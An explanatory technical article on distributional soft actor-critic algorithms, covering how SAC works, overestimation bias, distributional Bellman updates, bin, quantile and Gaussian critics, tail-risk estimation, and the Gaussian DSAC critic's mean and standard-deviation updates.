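# Distributional soft actor-critic, and what modelling the full distribution of returns does for safety in continuous control

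## What does an average value hide, and what is soft actor-critic?

Distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) is the name of two reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous control, in which a machine sets quantities such as joint torque, steering angle or engine thrust instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm that estimates the average future reward from each action, but they estimate the whole probability distribution of outcomes instead. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, did this to make the estimated averages more accurate. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DSAC*, wanted higher average performance too, but they also designed their version for risk, so that a user can train a policy to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete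 Soft Actor-Critic*, use the same abbreviation for a version of SAC that chooses from a finite list of actions, as in Atari games, and does not estimate a distribution of outcomes.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a state s, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and chooses an action a. The environment then produces a numerical reward r and the next state s′. The agent's policy, π, assigns each state a probability distribution over actions.

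The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting in this literature, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The return is random because the environment may respond differently to the same action, the reward may vary, and the policy may be random. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

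Adding up rewards to the end of every episode would be a slow and noisy way to estimate Q-values. The Bellman equation offers a shortcut, since it ties the value of one moment to the value of the next:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E denotes an average over the possible rewards, next states and next actions a′. An algorithm can therefore take one observed step, compute the target r + γQ(s′,a′) from its current estimate of Q, and move Q(s,a) slightly towards that target. This is called temporal difference learning. It is efficient, but it lets errors in one estimate spread to others.

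When the actions form a short list, an agent can compute the Q-value of each and take the action with the largest. Continuous control has too many possible actions for this. The simulated humanoid, a hard benchmark, has 21 action dimensions, and even with only three settings for each, there would be about ten billion combinations to compare at every step. Algorithms for such problems usually train a second neural network, the actor, to output an action directly. The first network, the critic, estimates returns, and training adjusts the actor so that its actions shift in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.

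### Two actions with the same average

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, and the episode ends after either one. Action A always returns 10. Action B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −28 with probability 0.05. The average return for B is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 28 = 11.4 − 1.4 = 10, the same as for A.

An ordinary critic trains by minimising squared error, and the prediction that minimises the expected squared error for a random quantity is its mean. After enough data, the critic outputs 10 for both A and B, even though B never returns 10. The worst 5% of outcomes average 10 under A and −28 under B, a tail average called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The critic's output doesn't include this difference, so an actor trained on it gets no signal favouring either action.

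Changing the rewards can sometimes correct the ranking. If −28 stands for a robot falling over and the designer thinks a fall is worse than that, the designer can set it to −40. The average of B then drops to 9.4, and an ordinary critic ranks A first. This works whenever someone can choose the right penalty for each harm in advance. But a user who accepts the penalties may still want to limit the size or frequency of bad outcomes, or to check after training how bad they are. Both require the agent to learn more about the returns than their mean.

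### How soft actor-critic works

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm in January 2018, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) revised it that December. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning and notes that modern implementations follow the December version, as do the steps below.

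**The objective.** Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected return. SAC adds a bonus for randomness at every step, so that the agent maximises the expected sum of

r + α H(π(·|s))

where H is the entropy of the policy in state s, the average of −log π(a|s). Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always does the same thing. The temperature α sets the weight of this bonus against reward, and as α goes to zero the ordinary objective comes back. A return that counts the bonus at each later step is a soft return, and its expectation is a soft Q-value. The first action earns no bonus in a soft Q-value, since the Q-value takes that action as given.

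The agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer that holds up to a million of them. For every environment step, it draws a random batch of 256 stored transitions and updates its networks on those. Older policies produced most of this data, which would make it unsuitable for many algorithms. SAC can use it because, as Kleuker and colleagues explain, a one-step target depends on the current policy only at the next state, where the algorithm can sample a new action a′ regardless of what the agent did at the time. Reusing data this way means SAC needs far less interaction with the environment than methods that require new samples for nearly every update.

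**The critic's target.** For each transition in the batch, SAC samples a′ from the current policy at s′ and forms the soft Bellman target

y = r + γ [ Q̄(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

and then changes the critic's weights so as to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y. The term −α log π(a′|s′) is the entropy bonus, estimated from a single sample: it is large when a′ was an improbable choice.

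The bar over Q marks the target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic. After each update the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic's current weights, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of any gap. Without the copy, the critic's training targets would depend on its own latest weights and shift with every update. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested the effect of copying speed on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, value estimates settled at every copying speed tested. When the policy was learning at the same time, fast copying made them diverge, because the actor and critic were each training on the other's errors.

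**The actor's update.** In theory the improved policy should give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). For a finite set of actions, and with exact updates, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating this step with exact evaluation converges to the best policy in the chosen class. In a continuous space nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so SAC fits a Gaussian to it. The actor network takes the state and outputs a mean and a spread. The algorithm then draws noise ε from a fixed distribution, computes the action as a function of the state and ε, and squashes the result into the range −1 to 1 that the motors accept. This is the reparameterisation trick: since the randomness sits in ε and outside the network, the action is a smooth function of the actor's weights. The algorithm can differentiate the critic's output with respect to the action, and the action with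 respect to the weights, and follow the slope down on

α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)

The second part pulls actions towards high estimated value, and the first keeps the Gaussian from collapsing to a point.

The temperature, α, sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. In the January version, users had to tune this balance for each task. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy of an ordinary problem unchanged, but in SAC it makes the entropy bonus count a tenth as much relative to reward. Haarnoja and colleagues found that when rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform and failed to exploit them. When rewards were too large, it became nearly deterministic early on and got stuck in poor solutions. The December version turns the bonus into a constraint. The user sets a target entropy, and α rises when the policy's average entropy is below the target and falls when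 it is above. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and −1 per dimension is the entropy of uniform noise over about 18% of a motor's range. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

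SAC's critic can be replaced because, as Kleuker and colleagues put it, the actor-critic structure and the entropy term define SAC, and the one-step Q-function is a convention. In roughly 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, they changed how the critic learns but kept the policy objective, and got better results in continuous control from targets that span several steps of replayed experience. The two distributional algorithms go further and change what the critic outputs.

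### Why noisy estimates turn into overestimates

Both DSAC papers also address a second weakness of learned Q-values, which is that they tend to be too high. Suppose the two actions are again worth 10 each, and the critic's estimate of each is off by a random error, uniform between −1 and 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the agent picks the action with the higher estimate and uses that estimate as the action's value, the value it uses will average 10.33, because picking the higher estimate favours positive errors.

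van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give the general figure for errors of this kind: with m equally good actions the excess is (m−1)/(m+1), which is a third for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also proved that the source of the errors is irrelevant. Noise in the environment, a network too stiff to fit the data and plain lack of experience all have this effect. A uniform excess would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would survive it. In practice the excess differs from one state and action to another, and the Bellman target passes it back to earlier states, so that the agent learns a wrong ranking. In the Atari games where the inflation was most extreme, van Hasselt and colleagues saw scores drop just as the overestimation set in.

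Fujimoto and colleagues showed that actor-critic methods also overestimate values, which was not obvious because these methods have no explicit step that takes a maximum. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so when the critic is inaccurate, the actor disproportionately favours actions whose values are overestimated. They proved the effect for small policy updates under mild assumptions and then measured it in DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states, compared them with the returns the policy actually earned over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates clearly too high on both robots they tried.

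The older remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and a second, independent set to evaluate it. In the example the second estimate of the chosen action averages 10, and the bias is gone. In an actor-critic method the independence is hard to get. Fujimoto and colleagues first used the slow target copy as the second opinion, and found it too similar to the current critic to be of much use. Two separately initialised critics did better but still learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's targets, and some overestimation remained. Their solution was clipped double Q-learning: train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates in the target,

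y = r + γ min( Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′) )

SAC adopted this, with its entropy term added, and Haarnoja and colleagues take the minimum in the actor's update as well. (Versions differ here: the pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has the actor follow the average of the critics.)

Taking the minimum introduces an error in the other direction. If one critic chooses between the two actions, and the target then uses the lower of two independent estimates of the chosen one, the average comes out at about 9.83 instead of 10. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this underestimation because they considered overestimation more harmful. An actor favours actions whose values are too high, which spreads the error, but it avoids actions whose values are too low, so that error mostly doesn't spread. Their tests support this choice on most tasks but not all. When they removed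 the minimum from their full algorithm, average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793. Duan and colleagues object that the underestimation could be considerable and that a second network adds a burden, and both complaints motivated their algorithm.

Taking the minimum adds a limited kind of caution. Two critics disagree most where their estimates are poor, and there the lower estimate is furthest below their average, so the agent leans towards states whose values it has estimated consistently. Fujimoto and colleagues count this as a benefit and describe the resulting policy updates as safer. But the caution responds to error in the estimates, not to the spread of the returns. Early in training, action B might look worse than A because its occasional −28 makes the critics disagree. Once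 both critics have settled on 10, the penalty disappears, even though B is still as dangerous.

### The entropy bonus does not make the agent cautious

Entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, not how varied its returns are. The word "soft", and the robustness that many authors credit to the entropy term, can therefore wrongly suggest that SAC already plays safe. Haarnoja and colleagues write that the policy gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive, and they present this as an advantage because it keeps alternatives open during learning. If the agent chooses between A and B with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), it takes each half the time and suffers the loss of 28 in one decision out of forty. Changing the temperature α makes no difference, because the two values are equal. If B were better by 0.1 on average, an agent with α = 0.05 would choose it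 about 88% of the time.

The claim that SAC is robust still has some merit. A SAC critic evaluates the policy together with its randomness. If small random deviations near the edge of a drop would send a robot over it, the average value of walking there is low, and the agent learns to keep its distance. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly argue that adding noise to the actions in the target gives higher values to actions that withstand disturbance. But this protection works only through the mean, and only against disturbances that resemble the policy's own noise. If a gust of wind topples the robot in one run out of twenty, whatever the motors do in the next second, the fall lowers the average by only a twentieth of the return it loses. The protection may also weaken at deployment, where users commonly switch off the noise and apply the mean action, which Haarnoja and colleagues found generally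 raises the return.

In the December paper, Haarnoja and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours of real time, using only flat ground. The robot then managed a slope, an obstacle of wooden blocks and a flight of steps, none of which it had met in training. The team attributes this to entropy maximisation, which is plausible but untested on the robot, because they ran no comparison there without the entropy bonus. Falls were a separate problem, since too many would eventually damage the machine. The team relied on the reward to prevent them, adding penalties for pitching too far and for stretching the front legs under the body, the two most common reasons the robot needed a manual reset.

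## How can an agent learn a distribution of returns?

An agent could learn the distribution of returns by running many episodes from every state and tallying the results. That is as slow for a distribution as it is for an average, and the Bellman shortcut works for both. The distributional Bellman equation ties the returns of one moment to those of the next:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(s′,a′)

The D marks equality in law, which means that both sides have the same probability distribution, though their values can differ on any given occasion. Two fair dice, for example, are equal in law but show different numbers five times out of six. One sample of the right-hand side is R + γG, where the environment produces the reward R and next state s′, the policy chooses a′, and G is a return drawn from Z(s′,a′). Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

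Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The distributional target is then 1 or 10, equally likely. An ordinary critic trains on the average, 5.5, which is a return the agent never receives.

Sobel analysed the variance of discounted returns in 1982, and Morimura and colleagues learned return distributions in 2010 to train risk-sensitive agents. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued that even an agent that only maximises the average return should learn the full distribution. Their algorithm led to most of the later work.

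### Why the updates converge for a fixed policy

To show that updates bring an estimate closer to the truth, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form (p = 1) it is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The cheapest way to move it pairs outcomes by rank, worst with worst and best with best, so the distance compares the two distributions quantile by quantile:

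d_p(F,G) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(τ) − G⁻¹(τ)|^p dτ )^(1/p)

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of F. If one estimate of the next return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another is 2 or 14 with equal probability, the gaps between their quantiles are 2 and 4. The distance for p = 1 is the average of these gaps, which is 3.

Backing both estimates up through a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9 turns them into 1 or 10, and 2.8 or 13.6. The gaps shrink to 1.8 and 3.6, and the distance to 2.7, which is 0.9 times what it was. Adding the same reward to both estimates does not change the gaps, and discounting multiplies each gap by γ. Where several next states and actions are possible, the backup mixes their distributions. Because the policy is fixed, both estimates get the same mixing weights, and two mixtures with the same weights are never further apart than their most distant pair of corresponding components.

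Each full round of updates multiplies the error of an estimate by at most γ, where the error is the estimate's distance from the truth at the state and action where that distance is largest. Bellemare and colleagues proved this property, called a γ-contraction, for every p ≥ 1. It guarantees that the update leaves only the true distribution unchanged and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, 69 rounds at least halve the error. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same argument and geometric rate for agents that learn compressed representations of their surroundings.

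The result depends on the choice of distance. Take two estimates, one with all its probability on 0 and the other with all of it on 10. After the backup they sit at 1 and 10. Total variation measures only how much probability the two place differently, so it is at its maximum both before and after the backup, even though the estimates have moved closer. Bellemare and colleagues note that the operator is not a contraction in total variation, in the Kolmogorov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) or in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities outcome by outcome, regardless of how far apart the outcomes lie. *Nonlinear Distributional Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018) proves that the operator is a contraction in the square root of the Cramér distance, which adds up squared differences between cumulative distributions. The factor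 is √γ, so guaranteeing the same reduction takes twice as many rounds as it would with a factor of γ.

### Why picking the best action breaks the guarantee

An agent that is learning to act also changes its policy, most simply by switching at every update to the action with the highest estimated mean return. Bellemare and colleagues use a small example to show that the distributional Bellman operator with this greedy choice is not a contraction in the Wasserstein distance, and they extend the result to other distances between distributions.

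One state leads, without reward, to a second state, where either of two actions ends the episode. The safe action returns 0. The gamble returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.01 higher. Suppose the current estimate is correct except that it puts the gamble's returns at 0.99 or −1.01. This estimate is 0.02 from the true distribution, but it gives the gamble a mean of −0.01. The operator therefore picks the safe action and passes a certain 0 back to the first state, where the true distribution is 1.01 or −0.99. The distance there is 1 (ignoring discounting), so a single update has multiplied the largest error by fifty.

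In this case the error is temporary, because the same update corrects the estimate of the gamble and the next one corrects the estimate for the first state. The error can last only if the two actions have equal means. If both means are exactly 0, the operator needs a rule for choosing between the actions, and Bellemare and colleagues construct one that depends on the current estimate and makes that estimate alternate forever between a certain 0 and an even gamble on 1 or −1.

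The instability does not affect the means. The choice of action depends only on means, so the mean of the backed-up distribution is exactly what the ordinary Bellman update would give, and it converges to the best achievable Q-value at the usual rate. The instability therefore doesn't matter to an agent that maximises average return, but it prevents a user from reading the risk off the critic. Actions A and B from the previous section (a certain 10, and a gamble between 12 and −28) are tied in this way, so a critic's estimated average could be correct at 10 after every update while its estimated chance of losing 28 jumped between 0 and 5%.

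The distributions do converge if only one policy is optimal, because there is then no tie, as *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts. In Ma and colleagues' method, the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy unique, but the optimality operator is still not a contraction. Actor-critic methods are also somewhat less prone to this problem than this example suggests, because their critics evaluate the actor's current policy, which changes gradually, and do not switch to a new best action at each update.

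### Gaussians, bins and quantiles

A return distribution can have any shape, but a network can output only finitely many numbers to represent it. With any such representation, a backup usually produces a distribution that cannot be represented exactly, so the algorithm has to replace it with one that can. This replacement is called a projection. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that convergence requires the combined step, backup followed by projection, to be a contraction.

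The most compact choice is a Gaussian, for which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Morimura and colleagues used this form in 2010, along with the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, and fitted it by minimising the KL divergence from the target. Duan and colleagues later used a Gaussian in Gaussian DSAC, whose training the next section describes. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization*, object that such Gaussian critics in effect minimise KL divergence, in which the Bellman update does not contract. Ma and colleagues object that a Gaussian cannot represent a distribution with a long tail on one side.

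C51, the algorithm Bellemare and colleagues introduced, uses fixed bins at 51 possible returns, equally spaced from −10 to 10, and its network outputs a probability for each. The backup moves each return z to r + γz, which usually falls between two bins, so a projection step splits its probability between them, with more going to the nearer one. Returns beyond either end count as the end value. Training is an ordinary classification problem that minimises the KL divergence between the projected target and the network's output.

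Minimising the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of returns would be preferable, but an agent sees one sampled transition at a time, and minimising the distance to single samples can give the wrong distribution. Suppose that a robot falls in 5% of episodes and that a critic learns an estimate μ of this probability, with a fall scored as 1 and no fall as 0. The Wasserstein distance from the critic's prediction to an observed episode is μ if the robot stayed up and 1 − μ if it fell. The average over many episodes is 0.95μ + 0.05(1 − μ), which is smallest at μ = 0, so the critic would learn that the robot never falls.

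On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline, against 79% for DQN, the deep Q-network it modified. C51 still chose actions by their mean returns, and Bellemare and colleagues left using the rest of the distribution to choose actions for later work. The rest of the distribution did contain information about danger. At one point in *Space Invaders*, three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and lose the game, and C51 assigned those actions a substantial probability of zero return. In 2018, Barth-Maron and colleagues applied distributional critics to continuous control with D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm. According to Hao and colleagues, D4PG adapts C51's projection and keeps its fixed range.

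Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned the bins around. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and lets the locations move. The network outputs m returns, each with probability 1/m, and places them at the quantile fractions

τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m)

With m = 4, the quantile levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal slices of probability. Placing m equally weighted points at the midpoint quantiles minimizes their 1-Wasserstein distance to the return distribution. QR-DQN does not require a preset range of returns, and its projection combined with the Bellman update is a γ-contraction in the strictest Wasserstein distance (p = ∞), which is the largest gap between matching quantiles. QR-DQN's median Atari score was 211% of the human baseline, compared with 178% for C51.

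Two later algorithms change how the fractions are chosen. Implicit quantile networks (IQN) draw them at random between 0 and 1 and give them to the network as an input, so a user can ask for any quantile. The fully parameterised quantile function (FQF) trains a second network to propose them. In all of these methods, the estimated 0.4-quantile can be lower than the estimated 0.3-quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Ma and colleagues list later designs that force the quantiles into the correct order. Quantile DSAC can use any of these methods.

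### Why the quantile loss finds a quantile

A critic that minimises squared error learns a mean. To learn a quantile, it needs a loss that charges different prices for guessing too high and too low. Let u be the target minus the estimate. The quantile regression loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

For τ = 0.3, each unit by which the estimate falls short of a return adds 0.3 to the loss, and each unit by which it exceeds a return adds 0.7. If the observed returns are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 20, an estimate of 0 falls short by a total of 32 units, so its loss is 9.6. An estimate of 2 exceeds one return by 2 and falls short of the others by a total of 24, so its loss is 1.4 + 7.2 = 8.6. An estimate of 4 has a loss of 4.2 + 5.4 = 9.6. The loss is lowest at 2, which is the 0.3-quantile because one return in five lies below it and two in five lie at or below it.

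Raising the estimate slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − τ for every return below it and reduces the loss at a rate of τ for every return above it. These changes cancel when a share τ of the returns lies below the estimate, so the loss is lowest there. The distance to each return does not affect this balance, so replacing the 20 with 200 leaves the 0.3-quantile at 2, although it moves the mean from 6.4 to 42.4.

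The loss has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps, and Dabney and colleagues suspected that this might hamper neural networks. They therefore replaced the absolute error near zero with a squared one, using the Huber loss:

L_κ(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise

The quantile Huber loss multiplies this smoother error by the same asymmetric weights, giving (1 − τ)L_κ(u) when the estimate is too high and τL_κ(u) when it is too low. Ma and colleagues also divide by κ, so that the slope far from zero matches that of the original loss. The smoothing moves the minimum slightly: with κ = 1, the best estimate for the five returns above is about 2.29 instead of 2. As κ shrinks, the estimate approaches the true quantile. When κ is larger than every error, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and at τ = 0.5 the best estimate is the mean. The "quantiles" in most of these critics are therefore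 close to true quantiles, provided that κ is small compared with the spread of returns.

To train the critic, the algorithm takes one transition and computes a target r + γθⱼ(s′,a′) from each of the m next-state quantiles θⱼ. It compares every target with every quantile θᵢ(s,a) and adds up the m² losses. Without the Huber smoothing, a step of gradient descent with step size η has a simple form:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ)

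The estimate moves up if fewer than a share τᵢ of the targets lie below it, and down if more do. Unlike the Wasserstein loss, the quantile regression loss is unbiased for a fixed target distribution, so the average step over many samples points the same way as the step computed from the full distribution.

### One backup in each form

In the example with reward 1 and γ = 0.9, the exact target is 1 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 4.5.

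With bins at 0, 5 and 10, the target of 10 falls exactly on a bin, so all of its 0.5 probability goes there. The target of 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability goes to 0 and one fifth to 5. The bins receive 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Splitting probability between neighbouring bins in this way keeps the mean at 5.5 but makes the distribution slightly wider.

Two quantiles, at fractions 0.25 and 0.75, represent 1 and 10 exactly. Three quantiles do worse. The outer two still converge to 1 and 10, but the middle one can converge to any value in between, because every such value is a valid median of this distribution. The estimated mean can therefore be anywhere from 4 to 7.

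A Gaussian fitted by KL divergence matches the mean and standard deviation. It peaks at 5.5, where no outcome lies, and puts about 11% of its probability below 0 and 16% above 10, where returns are impossible.

| Form | What it stores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 1 or 10, equally likely | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Bins at 0, 5, 10 | probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0 |
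| Two quantiles | 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Gaussian | mean 5.5, standard deviation 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | −3.8 |

An agent that maximised the mean could use any row equally well, but a cautious agent would use the last column, where the rows differ. The Gaussian overstates the risk here but understates it for action B. Action B's returns of 12 and −28 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8.7. A Gaussian with those values puts the average of its worst 5% at about −8, but the true average is −28. The Gaussian also gives a return of −28 or lower a probability of less than one in 100,000.

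### What goes missing in the tails

Bins tend to make the learned distribution wider than the true one. Suppose that a return of exactly 10 lies two steps ahead, nothing is random, and the rewards on the way are zero. With γ = 0.9, the true return is 8.1. Two backups through bins at 0, 5 and 10 give the correct mean of 8.1, but they assign a 2% probability to a return of 0, 34% to 5 and 64% to 10. C51's bins are much finer, which makes the effect smaller, but it may still be visible in practice. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find broad, nearly Gaussian distributions in deterministic Atari games, and they suspected that repeated discounting and rebinning were the cause. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, therefore suggest quantiles for environments with little randomness.

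Quantiles have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a rare event altogether. The lowest of m quantiles sits at the fraction 1/(2m), so none of them reflects a disaster less likely than that. With five quantiles, the lowest fraction is 0.1, and action B, with its 5% chance of −28, looks like a certain 12. The critic's estimate then omits the possible loss and overstates B's average return, which makes B appear better than A on average. Guaranteeing that the loss shows up takes more than ten quantiles, or more than 500 for a disaster with a probability of one in a thousand.

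Bootstrapping, which uses the critic's own estimates as targets, makes this worse because each backup can discard the same small probability again. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each of 100 steps, and its critic has 32 quantiles, the lowest at a fraction of about 1.6%. At the last step, a fall is too rare to affect any quantile. One step earlier, the target combines a 1% chance of falling now with a 99% chance of reaching a state where the critic's estimate includes no falls, so the quantiles miss the fall again. This repeats back to the first step, where the critic's estimate still includes no falls, although the true chance of one is 63%. A critic with bins would add up these small probabilities correctly, and an ordinary critic would at least get the average right. The example assumes exact quantile updates with fixed fractions. Huber smoothing lets some of the loss reach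 the lowest quantiles, and IQN's random fractions have no fixed floor, although IQN has to learn the extreme fractions from the few draws that land there.

Rowland and colleagues found a different kind of error in a problem with two states, where one gives a reward of 2 per step, the other gives −1, and γ = 0.9. With two quantiles, the critic puts half its probability on a return of 20, which has zero probability because the agent would have to stay in the better state forever to get it. The upper quantile in that state is its own target, so it stays at 20, since 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The other estimates depend on it and rise too. With 100 quantiles, one is still stuck at 20, but the rest fit the true distribution closely. If the rewards had the opposite signs, the same loop would produce an impossibly bad return. Risk measures that use only the outermost quantiles are the most vulnerable to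 such errors.

For finite problems in which the critic keeps a separate entry for each state, Rowland and colleagues prove that quantile learning converges with probability one. The proof needs weaker assumptions than the usual proofs for ordinary temporal difference learning, because each update is bounded however large the reward. But it converges to an approximation, whose 1-Wasserstein distance from the truth is at most

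(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

where V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100 and the bound is 5,000/m. For 32 quantiles that is 156, more than the whole range, so the bound promises nothing, and it would take 5,000 quantiles to guarantee an average error of 1. This is a worst case. If all randomness ends after ten steps, for example, the bound falls to about a tenth of that.

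*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) notes that quantile learning generally does not settle on the exact mean either, whereas ordinary temporal difference learning does. The error shrinks as the number of quantiles, m, grows, but possibly more slowly when rewards have heavy tails.

A small average error can also hide a large error in the tail, because the 1-Wasserstein distance averages over all quantiles. Rowland and colleagues, citing the 2023 textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, report that the largest error at any single quantile generally does not shrink as m grows. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) gives a bound on the largest error, but the bound depends on how smooth the return distribution is.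 Smoothness fails in cases such as a sudden penalty for a crash, which leaves a gap between ordinary and disastrous returns.

Learning more quantiles also takes more data. In the same paper, the largest sampling error grows as √(m/n), where n is the number of samples for each state and action, so four times as many quantiles require four times as many samples for the same accuracy. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, reach the same rate for learning one update at a time and show why extreme quantiles take longer to learn. The correction to a misplaced quantile scales with τ(1 − τ), which for the lowest of 32 quantiles is about a sixteenth of its value at the median. The noise in that quantile is also smaller, so it can eventually become accurate, but more slowly. Both papers study a fixed policy, a finite table of states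 and a simulator that can sample any state on request. A neural network that learns from a replay buffer has none of these advantages, and as its policy improves, the buffer receives fewer of the failures needed to estimate the lowest quantiles.

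## How does the Gaussian version of DSAC work, and does it reduce overestimated values?

Gaussian DSAC keeps most of soft actor-critic (SAC), including the replay buffer, entropy bonus, slowly updated target networks and automatic temperature, but replaces the critic. SAC trains two networks that each output a Q-value. Duan and colleagues train a single network that outputs the mean, Q(s,a), and standard deviation, σ(s,a), of a Gaussian estimate of the soft return for each state and action. The actor still maximises Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s), so σ affects its choice of actions only by changing how the critic learns the mean.

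### How the critic learns a mean and a standard deviation

For each stored transition, the algorithm samples a next action a′ from a slowly changing copy of the policy. It then draws one possible return, Z′, from the target critic's Gaussian at s′ and a′, and computes

y = r + γ [ Z′ − α log π(a′|s′) ]

SAC would use the estimated mean in place of Z′, which DSAC draws at random. The random draw passes the spread of later returns back to earlier states, so the critic can learn how much returns vary.

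The critic's Gaussian should match the distribution of these targets as closely as possible in KL divergence. The algorithm cannot compute that divergence directly, because it includes the unknown standard deviation of the targets. But only one part of it depends on the critic's weights, and sampled targets are enough to estimate that part. Minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood: training adjusts Q and σ to make the sampled targets as probable as possible. For a Gaussian, the loss for one target is, apart from a constant,

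(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term makes any given error cheaper when σ is large, and the second stops σ from growing without limit. Differentiating the loss gives the step for each output, before the learning rate scales it:

step in the mean = (y − Q) / σ²

step in the standard deviation = [ (y − Q)² − σ² ] / σ³

Suppose the target is 4 above the current mean, Q. An ordinary critic takes a step of 4. The Gaussian critic also takes a step of 4 if its standard deviation, σ, is 1, but a step of only 0.25 if σ is 4. The same error also updates σ. At σ = 1, an error of 4 is very improbable, so σ takes an upward step of 15. At σ = 4, the error equals one standard deviation, so σ doesn't change. Over many targets, σ² settles at their average squared distance from Q.

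### Why σ needs a floor and a clipping bound

Both formulas divide by a power of σ, so they give very large steps when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, an error of 4 produces a step of 400 in the mean and nearly 16,000 in the standard deviation. Duan and colleagues therefore never let σ fall below 1.

The floor on σ does not limit the effect of extreme targets. At σ = 1, a target 100 away from the mean gives σ a step of 9,999. A few such targets can make σ so large that the mean almost stops learning, because its steps are divided by σ². The algorithm therefore clips the target to within a distance b of the mean, Q, but only in the formula for σ. With b = 10, the step of 9,999 becomes 99. Since no clipped error exceeds b, σ always shrinks when it is above b. Together, the floor and the clipping keep σ roughly between 1 and 10, so the mean's steps range from full size down to a hundredth of that.

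On Ant, a floor of 1 gave the best final return of the values tried. Most of the clipping bounds tried also did better than no clipping, although the result depended somewhat on the bound b. Both limits are in units of return, so the same settings would behave quite differently on a task with much smaller or larger rewards. These experiments multiply all rewards by 0.2, so a Humanoid policy that earns 10,800 over 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 216. The floor is half a percent of that return, and the bound is about 5%.

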